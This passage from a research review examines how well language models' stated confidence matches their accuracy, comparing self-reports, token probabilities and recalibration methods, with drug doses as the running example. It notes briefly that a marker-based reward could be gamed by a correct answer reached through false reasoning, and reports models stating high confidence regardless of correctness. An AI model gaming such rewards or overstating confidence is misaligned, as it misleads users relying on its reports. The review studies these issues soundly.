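- The probability of "true" when the model is shown its own answer, which is Kadavath and colleagues' measure. It requires access to token probabilities.

A model's stated confidence could reflect the chance that its answer is right, how firmly it will stick to an answer it has already chosen, or a habit of phrasing learned from human text. Habit clearly plays some part when models give percentages. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, chat models predicting ages at death gave a multiple of 5% in 91% of their confidence reports. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites tests in which models with 3 to 9 billion parameters stated near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not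 they were right.

*Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi, 2026) compared three of these forms using short logic stories. In one, a pencil is in a red, white or blue box. If the story rules out red and white, the pencil must be in the blue box, but if it rules out only white, the pencil may or may not be in the blue box. The model, Qwen3 4B, handled the certain cases well. In the 300 uncertain cases, it wrongly expressed certainty 14% of the time when it completed a sentence in words, 27% when it could answer "I don't know", and 80% when it gave a score from 1 to 5.

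The comparison somewhat disadvantages the score, because the model had to give it without first writing an answer to rate. But an experiment on the model's internal activity also suggests that numerical scores respond less than sentences or answers do. Mazzaccara and colleagues found 20 internal features that push the model towards words such as "might", and strengthened them in cases where it had been wrongly certain. This corrected 32 of 34 sentences and turned 30 of 82 committed answers into "I don't know", but it lowered only 1 of 241 scores. Suppressing the same 20 features removed the hedges from answers that had been rightly uncertain. Suppressing the features most specific to certainty had no effect, so certainty seems to be this model's default. The study tested one small model with reasoning switched off, on questions of logic rather than recall.

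### The early case for asking

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, found that self-reports can be better calibrated than a model's output frequencies. They tested five assistants, including GPT-4, on trivia, science questions and TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. Most of these models did not provide token probabilities, so the researchers asked each question ten times and used the share of answers that agreed. They called this share the model's probability, but it is a form of semantic confidence.

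| GPT-4, calibration error | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of ten answers that agree | 0.078 | 0.219 | 0.445 |
| One guess with a percentage | 0.024 | 0.201 | 0.350 |
| Four guesses, each with a percentage | 0.041 | 0.056 | 0.198 |
| One guess with a phrase such as "likely" | 0.051 | 0.148 | 0.241 |

In the third row, the guess with the highest percentage counts as the answer. Tian and colleagues asked for alternatives because doing so also makes people less overconfident. For the last row, they converted each phrase to a number using a survey of 123 people. When they instead set each number to how often GPT-4 had been right when it used that phrase on other questions, the error on TruthfulQA fell to 0.082. GPT-4's hedges were therefore informative, but they corresponded to different probabilities than people assign to the same phrases.

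The improvement was mainly in calibration. On TriviaQA and SciQ, GPT-4's percentages were only about as good as agreement for choosing which answers to keep. The improvement also varied by model. On SciQ, Claude 1's percentages had a higher calibration error than agreement (0.265 against 0.216), and Llama 2's results were mixed.

### Checking a percentage against its rivals

A model can report high confidence in each of two answers that can't both be true. Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, attribute this to suggestibility, meaning that a model with little information about a claim tends to accept it because it appears in the prompt. They found some support for this on TriviaQA, where the model's total confidence across ten candidate answers tended to be higher for questions it had answered wrong.

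Their correction, called DINCO, has the model write several rival answers and rate each one in a separate prompt. It then divides the confidence in the original answer by the total:

corrected confidence = *f*(*c*₀) / max(1, *f*(*c*₀) + Σ *w*(*c*) *f*(*c*))

Here *f* is the self-reported confidence, *c*₀ is the original answer, and *c* is each rival answer. A small second model sets the weight *w*, which is low for rivals that repeat one another or don't contradict the original. Suppose a model gives 90% to its original answer, "500 mg twice a day", 60% to "250 mg once a day" and 30% to "1,000 mg three times a day". The total is 180%, so the corrected confidence is 50%. DINCO then averages this with the share of repeated answers that agree. If four out of five agree, the final confidence is 65%.

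These are results for three of the tests:

| | TriviaQA, Qwen3 8B | SimpleQA, GPT-4.1 | Claims in biographies, Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error, probability of "true" | 0.240 | 0.547 | 0.433 |
| Calibration error, repeated answers | 0.236 | 0.220 | 0.162 |
| Calibration error, DINCO | 0.097 | 0.089 | 0.076 |
| AUROC, probability of "true" | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| AUROC, repeated answers | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
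| AUROC, DINCO | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.77 |

DINCO used five rival answers and five repeated answers. On TriviaQA, 100 repeated answers alone did not match its results, so the rival answers add information that repetition does not.

The method works less well for users who can see only the model's text. When Wang and Stengel-Eskin used stated percentages without token probabilities, GPT-4.1's calibration error on SimpleQA was 0.161, still far lower than without the correction, but its AUROC was only 0.61. Gemini 2.5 Flash's AUROC was 0.70.

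The method also depends on there being only one right answer. If a model rightly gave 90% to both "500 mg twice a day" and "850 mg once a day", the method would cut each to 50%, because the second model would probably judge the two doses contradictory.

### Training better self-reports

Developers can also train a model to give better percentages. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, used reinforcement learning with a reward of 2*p* − *p*² for a right answer and −*p*² for a wrong one, where *p* is the stated confidence. If an answer has a chance *q* of being right, the average reward is

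*q*(2*p* − *p*²) − (1 − *q*)*p*² = 2*pq* − *p*²

which is highest when *p* equals *q*. Rewarding only right answers, by contrast, gives a model no reason to report doubt.

On factual questions, the calibration error fell from 0.383 to 0.049 after training, while accuracy rose slightly from 34.5% to 35.8%. The model's average confidence was about 52 points above its accuracy before training and about 5 points above it afterwards. The trained model's confidence also helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Its Brier score was 0.166, better than the 0.23 it would have scored by giving every answer a confidence of 35.8%.

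Training of this kind can stall if a model always states high numbers. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* that three open models stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their answers to maths problems. Reinforcement learning uses only the answers a model produces during training, so a model that almost never writes "40%" has almost no chance to learn when 40% would be right.

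Their remedy is to first fine-tune the model on examples that cover the whole confidence scale. The target confidence for each example is halfway between the model's success rate on the question and the result of that particular attempt, which counts as 100% if right and 0% if wrong. If the model solves a problem 60% of the time, its right answers get a target of 80% and its wrong answers get a target of 30%.

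| Qwen3 8B | Calibration error, maths | Calibration error, other questions | AUROC, other questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| Reinforcement learning that rewards calibration | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| The same, after fine-tuning on the whole scale | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.71 |

All the training used maths problems. The other questions included TriviaQA and PopQA, so some of the improvement carried over to recalling facts, but it was much smaller for discrimination than for calibration. A developer who wanted reliable confidence percentages for doses would probably need to train on questions about doses.

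### Being right and standing by an answer

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) tested whether a model's self-reported confidence reflects how likely its answer is to be correct or how likely it is to stick with that answer. The model answered a question and rated its confidence. Kumaran then showed it the answer and had it choose between sending the answer to a user and replacing it with "I don't know". Kumaran didn't tell the model about this choice until after it had given its rating.

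Across eight models and four sets of questions, self-reports predicted the later choice better than they predicted whether the answer was right, by an average of 0.16 AUROC. Token probability predicted both about equally well. In models without reasoning, token probability also separated right answers from wrong ones better than self-reports did, with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80 compared with 0.51 to 0.68.

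This gap alone doesn't show that self-reports measure commitment. If a model abstains whenever it estimates a low chance of being right, a self-report that accurately states that estimate will still predict abstention better than it predicts whether the answer is right. Kumaran therefore removed the part of each self-report that token probability could account for. In models without reasoning, the remainder still predicted abstention (median AUROC 0.64) but not whether the answer was right (0.49).

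Random error could produce much the same pattern. If a model bases both its rating and its choice on the same partly wrong estimate, the error will affect both and be unrelated to the truth. The best evidence against this explanation is that the remainder was lower for right answers than for wrong ones in several tests.

The model's internal activity supports the same conclusion. Kumaran trained simple classifiers on Gemma 4 31B's activity just after the answer, before the model had seen the choice. The classifiers predicted the choice with an AUROC of 0.94, but the answer's correctness with only 0.66. Whatever the cause, when a model says it is "90% sure" of a dose, that is better evidence that it will keep its answer than that the answer is correct.

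### Hard and easy questions

People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, because their confidence changes less than their accuracy. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* used an analysis plan registered in advance and found the same hard-easy effect in eleven language models. Overall, the models' stated confidence was 88% and their accuracy was 79%. They were overconfident on logic problems from a law school entrance test, where accuracy was 59%, and nearly all of them were underconfident on the easier science and reading questions.

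Those tests differ in more than difficulty, so the researchers also built one in which only difficulty varies. The prompt gives a model someone's sex and current age. The model then predicts their age at death and states the chance that the prediction is within a given number of years. Official life tables supply the true chance.

| Prediction must be within | Average stated confidence | True chance |
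|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 34.2% | 9.6% |
| 20 years | 80.5% | 92.0% |

Reasoning models did much better than chat models on this test, with a calibration error of 0.037 against 0.150. But the test covers only forecasting, and a model that can estimate how hard a forecast is may still report as much confidence in the doses it gets wrong as in those it gets right.

If self-reported confidence about drugs follows this pattern, it will be too high for doses and too low for mechanisms, since ChiDrug's dosage questions were much harder for models than its mechanism questions.

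Hedges may also respond too little to difficulty. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) had another model rate, from 0 to 1, how assertive each step of a reasoning model's working sounded. The open model QwQ 32B got 87% of a set of competition maths problems right and 11% of a set of expert questions, but its average assertiveness fell only from 0.75 to 0.55. These ratings aren't probabilities, so they can't be used to calculate a calibration error, but a reader would get little warning of how much less reliable the answers to the expert questions were.

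Gani and colleagues mainly studied whether a model's hedges match its internal confidence, and found that the answer depends on how one measures that confidence. For QwQ on the expert questions, average internal confidence was 0.82 on a measure based partly on hidden activity, 0.61 on one based on token probabilities, and 0.70 on one based on repeated sampling. Training models to reason did not by itself bring their wording closer to any of these measures.

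### Medical questions and newer models

A team at the Charité hospital in Berlin tested self-reports on 2,000 multiple-choice questions from 20 medical specialties. Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, report these averages:

| | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 |
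| GPT-5 mini | 88.6% | 0.091 |
| GPT-5 nano | 84.6% | 0.092 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 |

The average error across models ranged from 0.041 for questions about skin to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, where the models were overconfident and least accurate. Some of this spread is due to chance, because each specialty had 100 questions. With that many questions, even a perfectly calibrated model that gave every answer 90% confidence would show an error of about 0.02. The prompt was also confusing because it asked models to rate their "uncertainty" on a scale where 100 meant certain.

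The study doesn't report discrimination, so it can't show whether the percentages would help a doctor find mistakes. Boie and colleagues also warn that models may use the scale differently, so the ranking may partly reflect how each model reports confidence.

Some newer models score better than they would by stating the same confidence for every answer. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 private multiple-choice questions, some of which asked for arbitrary details, such as a particular word in a Harry Potter novel. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best Brier score, 0.103 (lower is better). Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 82.7% of the time, so stating that figure for every answer would have scored 0.143. But five models did worse than the 0.1875 expected from guessing at random and stating 25% confidence. One of them, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite,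 scored 0.367, so a recent model can still be poorly calibrated.

Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, compares stated confidence with accuracy for later models reading values from charts. GPT-5.6 Sol stated 98% confidence on average and was right 97% of the time. Claude Fable 5 was equally accurate but stated 89%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro stated 98% and was right 84% of the time. Sánchez also reports that in a harder test, where models had to find answers among financial documents, they stated the same confidence whether they were right or wrong. That test had only 41 questions, and both tests measure reading rather than recall.

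A model's self-reported confidence can be somewhat informative even at the edge of its ability. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra select open geometry conjectures that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of solving. On the 87 conjectures that remained after an audit, its ratings separated successes from failures with an AUROC of 0.71. Without the 50% cut-off, the AUROC might have been higher, because the list would have included problems the model rated as hopeless.

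A literature search up to early December 2026 found no test of self-reported confidence on recalled facts for GPT-6 or later OpenAI models.

### Why comparisons disagree

Tian and colleagues favoured self-reports, but Bentegeac and colleagues found that token probability was better at separating correct answers from incorrect ones in all nine of their models. Kim and Kang cite two more results from 2024: Ni and colleagues found that token probability worked better for less common questions, and Miao Xiong and colleagues found that agreement between repeated answers worked better than self-reports.

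Kim and Kang show that such conclusions can depend on where researchers read the token probability. In their test of the same answers after two prompts, switching from the bare question to the prompt that had produced the answers changed the gap between token probability and self-reports by about as much as the gap itself:

| Average over 20 combinations of model and dataset | Size of the gap after the bare question | Change in the gap | Combinations where the better measure clearly switched |
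|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | 0.304 | 0.287 | 8 |
| AUROC | 0.145 | 0.189 | 8 |

The change favoured token probability on AUROC in all 20 combinations. Whether it also did so on calibration error depended on the model's accuracy, because the second prompt raised token probabilities from far too low to too high. The higher probabilities usually helped when the model was right more than half the time, and never helped when it was right less often.

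Most of the change in AUROC came from the instruction. Asking only for a short guess, without mentioning confidence, was enough to remove the advantage of self-reports. Two studies that both leave confidence out of the prompt can therefore reach opposite conclusions.

The earlier findings may all be right for the prompts that produced them, but differences in prompts don't explain every disagreement. When the models answered multiple-choice questions with a letter, changing the prompt changed the AUROC gap by only 0.043 on average and never changed which measure was better. Bentegeac and colleagues used multiple-choice questions, so their result probably doesn't depend much on the prompt. Tian and colleagues compared self-reports with repeated answers, so their result doesn't show that self-reports are better than token probabilities.

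Kim and Kang also tested self-reported confidence by giving models an answer to rate. The models gave a right answer only 0.056 more confidence than another model's plausible wrong answer to the same question, and in 22% of pairs they gave it less. Their confidence in two accepted spellings of the same right answer differed by 0.114, about twice as much. A model might therefore give different percentages to "500 mg" and "0.5 g", which are the same dose. The main tests used short English answers from open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and no reasoning, so larger commercial models may be better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

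### One percentage for a whole explanation

A percentage for a dose has a clear meaning, because the dose is either acceptable or not. An explanation can be partly true. Suppose a model explains metformin with these claims, and these made-up figures are the true chances that each is right:

| Claim | Chance of being true |
|---|---|
| Metformin lowers blood glucose | 99% |
| The liver makes less glucose | 95% |
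| Metformin enters liver cells | 95% |
| It inhibits complex I | 90% |
| Inhibiting complex I in the liver is what lowers glucose | 60% |

On average, 88% of these claims will be true, but the chance that all five are true can't exceed 60%. A user who asked how the drug works mostly needs the figure for the last claim, while one who asked which organ it acts on needs the 95%. A stated confidence of 88% is calibrated if a grader measures the share of true claims, but overconfident by at least 28 points if one error makes the explanation wrong. The prompt "how confident are you?" alone doesn't specify which figure the model should give.

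Existing tests rarely settle this. Müller and colleagues collected self-reports on long scientific answers but graded only the final verdict or number. Wang and Stengel-Eskin came closer by averaging a model's confidence over the claims in each biography and comparing the result with the share that were true. When they used the probability of "true" as the confidence measure, the correlation was 0.07 with Qwen3 8B and −0.08 with Gemma 3 4B, so it gave almost no indication of which biographies were more accurate. With DINCO, the correlations rose to 0.52 and 0.72. But readers can't tell from an average which claim to check, even when it tracks a biography's overall accuracy well.

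Guo and colleagues make the same objection to a single score for a chain of reasoning, and trained a second version of their model to write a marker wherever it was uncertain. The reward was 5 for a right answer without the marker, 3.5 for a right answer with it, 0 for a wrong answer with it and −2 for a wrong answer without it. If the chance of being right is *q*, using the marker pays when

3.5*q* > 5*q* − 2(1 − *q*)

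which is when *q* is below about 57%. Across six sets of factual questions, the share of wrong answers that contained a marker rose from 38% to 59%. A marker in the middle of an explanation shows the reader where to look, but the reward depended only on whether the final answer was right. A model could earn the full 5 points for a correct answer reached through a false mechanism.

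## Specific and vague answers

A model that is unsure of a claim can also make the claim less specific. Asked for metformin's starting dose, it could give any of these answers:

- 500 mg twice a day
- 500 to 1,000 mg a day
- a low dose, raised slowly

All three answers can be true, and the range covers every starting dose on the US labels. But a patient can learn what to take only from the first, and the three warrant different levels of confidence.

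### A claim can't be less probable than one that implies it

If claim A implies claim B, then B is true whenever A is, and perhaps in other cases too:

P(B) = P(A) + P(B and not A) ≥ P(A)

If a specific answer implies a vaguer one, a model should be at least as confident in the vaguer one. For example, anyone who takes 500 mg twice a day takes between 500 and 1,000 mg a day, so a model that assigns a probability of 60% to the exact dose should assign at least 60% to the range. The rule doesn't apply to "a low dose, raised slowly", which sounds vaguer but adds a claim about later increases.

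Suppose a model broke this rule by assigning a probability of 80% to the exact dose and only 60% to the range. Someone betting against it at those odds could sell a $1 bet on the exact dose for 80 cents and buy a $1 bet on the range for 60 cents. They would be sure to keep the 20-cent difference, because the bet on the range pays out whenever the bet on the exact dose does.

Models do break the rule. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) tested three models on it and on two other rules of probability. When asked about each event in a separate chat, almost every model broke each rule in more than half of the scenarios. When asked about related events in one chat, Gemini broke a rule in 10% of scenarios and Gemma 4 31B in one out of 30. A user who asks about an exact dose in one chat and a range in another may therefore get inconsistent probabilities.

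The results of other tests also depend on the set-up. *OptimismBench* (2026) reports that five recent models rated "A and B" as more probable than "A" on only 0% to 10% of items in English. But Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, found that forecasts of stock returns became less consistent when the events had richer logical connections, and that irrelevant details could make the inconsistency ten times worse.

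Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, tested the rule on two-step questions. A comparable pair would be "What is the starting dose of the most widely prescribed drug for type 2 diabetes?" and "What is the starting dose of metformin?" They expected more confidence on the second kind of question, which has one less step. Semantic confidence, based on 16 answers, was lower for the easier question 31% of the time. Self-reported confidence broke the rule only 4.9% of the time, mainly because it was almost always close to 100%.

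The 31% is a rough estimate, since it comes from only sixteen answers, and it probably overstates the problem. A model that mistook another drug for the most prescribed one could be more confident of that drug's dose than of metformin's without contradicting itself.

### How general claims hide errors

Suppose a model states every claim with 95% confidence, and 97% of its general claims but only 60% of its specific ones are true. In an explanation with nine general claims and one specific claim, about 93% of the claims will be true on average, so the model will look overconfident by less than 2 percentage points. When the model gives only a dose, which is a single specific claim, it will look overconfident by 35 points. The explanation has a smaller gap only because most of its claims are general and therefore harder to get wrong.

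This kind of padding raises factual precision because the metric counts every claim equally. Min and colleagues note that a text with fewer facts may also score higher. *Core* (2024) suggests that a model could score well by stating facts that are obvious in the field. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025) reports that when an answer got the key information wrong, its precision was low over the first few claims and rose as more followed, so length hid important errors.

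A model can also be underconfident about general claims. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* found that models were underconfident about their widest predictions of ages at death. In that test, overconfidence grew by about 7 points in chat models and 2 in reasoning models for every 10-point drop in the best achievable chance of being right. Explanations will therefore look well calibrated only if the model's confidence in general claims roughly matches how often those claims are right.

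A dose question leaves less room for generality, but a model that is unsure of the number can still give a range.

### Ranges for numbers

A model's 90% ranges are calibrated if 90% of them contain the right value. In published tests, far fewer do.

Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, asked small commercial models for rough estimates, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania. The answers were powers of ten. Ranges that should have held the right answer 99% of the time held it about 65% of the time. For GPT-4o mini, the team also built ranges from token probabilities, by adding up the most probable answers until they reached the requested confidence:

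| Confidence requested | Ranges the model wrote that held the answer | Ranges from token probabilities that held it |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 85% |
| 95% | 59% | 89% |
| 99% | 64% | 90% |

The ranges the model wrote were no more likely to hold the answer when the request was for 99% confidence instead of 90%. Token probabilities did better, but a range can always hold more answers by being wider. The Winkler score therefore charges for width as well as for misses:

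score = (*u* − *l*) + (2/α) × *d*

Here *l* and *u* are the ends of the range, α is 1 minus the stated confidence, and *d* is how far the right value lies outside the range (0 if it is inside). Lower scores are better. Suppose a drug's only correct dose is 1,000 mg a day. A 90% range of 500 to 1,000 mg scores 500, and a uselessly wide range of 0 to 3,000 mg scores 3,000. A range of 500 to 850 mg misses the correct dose and scores 350 + 20 × 150 = 3,350, which is worse than the uselessly wide range. By this score, the ranges derived from GPT-4o mini's token probabilities were better than the ranges it wrote out at 95% and 99% confidence, but worse at 90%.

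Newer models are also overconfident. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) had 11 models search news articles and forecast 1,000 numbers with 90% ranges. Gemini 3.1 Pro's ranges held the right value 79.1% of the time, GPT-5.4's 75.3% and DeepSeek v3.2's 61.5%. The ranges were too narrow, but all the models gave wider ones when their estimates were further off, so the width still indicated the likely error. In *CausalDS* (2026), which tests data analysis, GPT-6 Astra's 95% ranges for the size of an effect held the right value 46% of the time.

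More reasoning doesn't reliably fix overly narrow ranges. In Qin and Andriushchenko's test, it raised the share of ranges that held the right value from 65% to 73% for Claude Opus 4.5, but GPT-5.1 did best at medium effort. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) reports that 95% ranges held the right value only 9% to 44% of the time, and that more reasoning made no significant difference. In both that study and Epstein and colleagues' test, widening the ranges by an amount calculated from questions with known answers largely fixed the problem.

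Forecasts and rough estimates are harder than recalling a dose from a label, so these figures may not apply to doses. A dose range is also ambiguous. "500 to 1,000 mg a day" could mean that any amount in that range is acceptable, or that the model doesn't know which amount in that range is right. A reader who assumed the first meaning might choose 600 mg, which isn't on the label.

### Marking answers at several levels

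Most tests of short answers accept only one level of detail. *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap* (2024) introduced answer keys with several levels, from the most specific to the least. An answer counts as accurate if it matches any level, and it earns a separate score for how informative it is:

informativeness = exp(−λ(*i* − 1))

where *i* is the most specific level that it matches and λ sets how quickly the credit falls. A wrong answer earns 0. If the exact dose of metformin is level 1 and the range is level 2, a λ of 0.5 gives them 1 and 0.61.

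A later paper, *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence* (2026), describes fine-tuning models to give a less specific answer when they are unsure of the exact one. All the models learned to do this to some extent.

### Replacing doubtful claims in long answers

Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, apply the same idea to long texts. Their method, selective abstraction, has six steps:

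1. The model writes an answer and splits it into atomic claims.
2. It rates its confidence in each claim from 0 to 100.
3. For each claim below a chosen threshold, it writes a series of less specific versions, such as "born in Warsaw, Poland", "born in Poland" and "born in Europe". Each version has to follow from the one before.
4. It rates every version. The prompt states the probability rule, so a version that follows from the original claim should get at least as much confidence.
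5. A program keeps the most specific version that scores above the threshold, or drops the claim if none does.
6. The model joins the remaining claims into a new text.

For metformin, this method could turn "lowers blood glucose by inhibiting complex I in the liver" into "lowers blood glucose by acting on the liver" and then into "lowers blood glucose". Only the last version avoids the dispute over where the drug acts. The method depends on the model writing valid series. In a manual check of 582 steps, 96.2% were valid.

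Goren and colleagues measure risk as the share of claims that Wikipedia doesn't support. They measure the information in a claim by how far it narrows down what it could be about:

*I* = 1 − ln(number that fit the claim) / ln(number of that kind)

Wikidata, a public database, lists 12,352,844 people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. "Born in London" therefore has an information score of 0.39, and "born in England" has a score of 0.28. The share of information retained is the new text's total score divided by the original's.

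They tested GPT-5.2 and four open models on 183 requests for biographies and 76 questions on other subjects. Raising the threshold lowers the risk but removes information, so they plotted one against the other and compared the areas under the curves. A smaller area is better:

| Area × 100 | Deleting doubtful claims | Replacing them |
|---|---|---|
| Biographies, GPT-5.2 | 11.6 | 7.5 |
| Biographies, average of five models | 47.2 | 38.5 |
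| Other subjects, average of five models | 25.8 | 22.1 |

Replacing claims worked better than deleting them for every model on both sets. It also worked better than letting the model rewrite each doubtful claim freely, but by a smaller margin, about 7% to 8% on average, so much of the benefit probably comes from rewriting rather than from the ordered series.

In one answer by gpt-oss-120b about the 1967 outbreak of Marburg virus, 26% of the claims initially lacked support. A threshold of 90 reduced this to 14% and kept 83% of the information, while a threshold of 98 reduced it to 6% and kept 47%. The description of the death rate changed from "at least 20%" to "double-digit".

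The threshold isn't the probability that a claim is right, though. In Qwen3 4B's biography of an American football player, 46% of the claims still lacked support at a threshold of 95. Goren and colleagues therefore also offer a way to choose the threshold using answers marked right or wrong. On average, this brought the risk close to the chosen target.

They also compared three kinds of confidence score, using gpt-oss-120b's biographies:

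| | Area × 100 | AUROC for claims |
|---|---|---|
| Self-reported confidence | 44.3 | 0.74 |
| Best score based on token probabilities | 52.3 | 0.69 |
| Probability of "true" | 69.4 | 0.35 |

An AUROC of 0.35 means that false claims usually scored higher than true ones. Self-reports did best, the opposite of Bentegeac and colleagues' result for multiple-choice questions. But this comparison covers only one model and one kind of text. It also puts token probability at a disadvantage, because Goren and colleagues calculated the probabilities by feeding the separated claims back into the model, so the scores don't measure how confident the model was when it first wrote the text. Even so, when token probabilities guided both methods, replacing claims beat deleting them by 27%.

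### When a vague answer is useless

The main objection to vaguer answers is that they can be true without being useful to the person who asked. A clinician writing a prescription needs a number, and if the answer is "a low dose", they still have to check the label. Goren and colleagues' measure of information doesn't capture this, because it depends on how rare a property is, not on whether anyone needs to know it. They note that medical uses would need their own definitions of risk and information.

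They also tested usefulness directly by having a language model compare 100 pairs of original and less specific answers without knowing which was which. It preferred the less specific answer in 58 pairs and the original in 21, and called the rest ties. But for GPT-5.2, the less specific answer won only 3 of 20 comparisons and lost 12. In many of those losses, the two answers were about equally accurate, so the change had removed detail without removing errors. As models become more accurate, less specific answers may become less useful than the originals.

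Scoring can account for this by giving less credit for vague answers and taking points off for wrong ones. Suppose a model has a 45% chance of giving the right dose and a 90% chance of giving a range that contains it. These are the average scores under the formula for informativeness, with and without a penalty of 1 point for a wrong answer:

| | Exact dose | Range | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
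| λ = 1, no penalty | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0 |
| λ = 1, with penalty | −0.10 | 0.23 | 0 |
| λ = 3, with penalty | −0.10 | −0.06 | 0 |

Without a penalty, the model scores best by guessing the dose, even though most guesses will be wrong. Adding the penalty makes the range the best answer. In the last row, a correct range earns only 0.05, as it might for a clinician who needs one number, and the model scores best by answering "I don't know."

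## Whether one confidence score can be read alike for both kinds of fact

A hospital that builds a drug-information tool on a language model might want one simple rule, such as "trust any claim with a confidence above 0.9 and look up the rest". The rule works for both doses and mechanisms only if four assumptions hold:

1. Within each kind of fact, true claims tend to have higher confidence than false ones.
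2. A given confidence means the same accuracy for doses as for mechanisms.
3. Both of these remain true after post-training and on new questions.
4. The graders who tested the rule were equally strict about both kinds.

### Separating true from false within each kind

The evidence that token probability tracks accuracy is fairly good for short answers, as in Bentegeac and colleagues' test on medical licensing questions. It is weaker for claims inside longer answers, both in Obeso and colleagues' test and on HalluEntity's biographies. A threshold on token probability would therefore probably catch a larger share of wrong doses than of wrong claims in explanations.

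Even if confidence separated true from false equally well for both kinds, one threshold could still give different results. Let *p* be the share of claims that are true, *s* the share of true claims above the threshold and *f* the share of false claims above it. The accuracy of the claims that pass is

*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

GPT-4o answered 66% of the dosage questions and 92% of the mechanism questions correctly on ChiDrug, Wu and colleagues' multiple-choice test. Suppose that for both kinds of question, 80% of its right answers and 20% of its wrong ones passed the confidence threshold. Then 89% of the dosage answers that passed would be right, compared with 98% of the mechanism answers. The error rate among answers that passed would be about five times as high for dosage, although the AUROC could be the same for both kinds.

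For a confidence score to mean the same thing for doses and mechanisms, GPT-4o would have to be more confident about mechanisms on average. If it were calibrated on both kinds of fact, its average confidence would equal its accuracy on each, 66% for doses and 92% for mechanisms.

### When the same score means different accuracy

No published test compares doses with mechanisms in this way, but several compare other kinds of fact. In 2024, Chen and colleagues asked small open models about 10,000 questions on each of three relations: the year a person was born, who founded a business and who composed a piece of music. They measured confidence by how little a model's repeated answers contradicted its original one, and also by the percentage the model stated. These are the calibration losses, multiplied by 100:

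| | Birth years | Founders | Composers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, repeated answers | 1.34 | 9.65 | 3.84 |
| LLaMA 7B, repeated answers | 33.56 | 26.47 | 25.56 |
| Mistral 7B, stated percentage | 139.02 | 143.70 | 94.66 |
| LLaMA 7B, stated percentage | 60.40 | 79.34 | 56.83 |

Some of these losses are above 1 before scaling. The squared gap between two numbers from 0 to 1 cannot exceed 1, so the formula must count each gap twice, once for "true" and once for "false". On that reading, the typical gap between confidence and accuracy in the first row was about 8 percentage points for birth years, 22 for founders and 14 for composers, so the same score from the same model meant different things for different relations.

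The order of the relations also changed between models. With repeated answers, birth years had the lowest loss for Mistral but the highest for LLaMA. These results don't show that numbers are generally better or worse calibrated than names, and a hospital couldn't assume that a gap it found in one model would appear in another.

Mistral's calibration curve for birth years was close to ideal for all people combined and for American and French people, but Chen and colleagues call the calibration dismal for almost all Indian and Chinese people. It was also worse for less well-known people. The questions all had the same format and were about the same kind of fact, so something else about the facts must have caused the difference.

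*QA-Calibration of Language Model Confidence Scores* (Manggala, Mastakouri and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the average calibration error is 0.5, but the error is 0.8 for a user who asks only about countries and 0.2 for one who asks only about politics.

### Correcting each group separately

If the groups differ, developers can correct the scores in each one. Chen and colleagues' method, which they call reconfidencing, has four steps:

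1. Take the model's internal representation of each question, a long list of numbers.
2. Use a decision tree to sort the questions into eight groups, so that each group contains questions on which the model is overconfident or underconfident by similar amounts.
3. Fit a separate correction in each group, using answers marked right or wrong. The correction can raise or lower scores but can't reverse their order.
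4. Assign each new question to a group and apply that group's correction.

The method helped most with Mistral's stated percentages for composers. An ordinary correction, fitted to all the questions together, reduced the Brier score (again multiplied by 100) from 128 to 34 but the grouping loss only from 9.6 to 9.1. Correcting each group separately reduced the Brier score to 27 and the grouping loss to 0.9.

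Correcting confidence by group did not help with open-ended questions. The closest of these tests to questions about mechanisms was a set of medical flashcards, which ask such things as how low magnesium affects a hormone and calcium levels. LLaMA 13B's Brier score on the flashcards was worse after the correction by group (32.6) than after the ordinary correction (29.6). Its score on TruthfulQA was also worse (41.4 compared with 38.9). Both sets had 1,000 questions or fewer, so the groups may have been too small for reliable corrections. But the method gave slight improvements on two sets of short factual questions that were also limited to 1,000, so size probably isn't the whole explanation.

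Manggala and colleagues also warn that a separate correction for each group can overfit when the group is small, meaning it fits chance patterns in the marked answers. To avoid this, they first fit a smoother correction that shares data between groups, then adjust each group.

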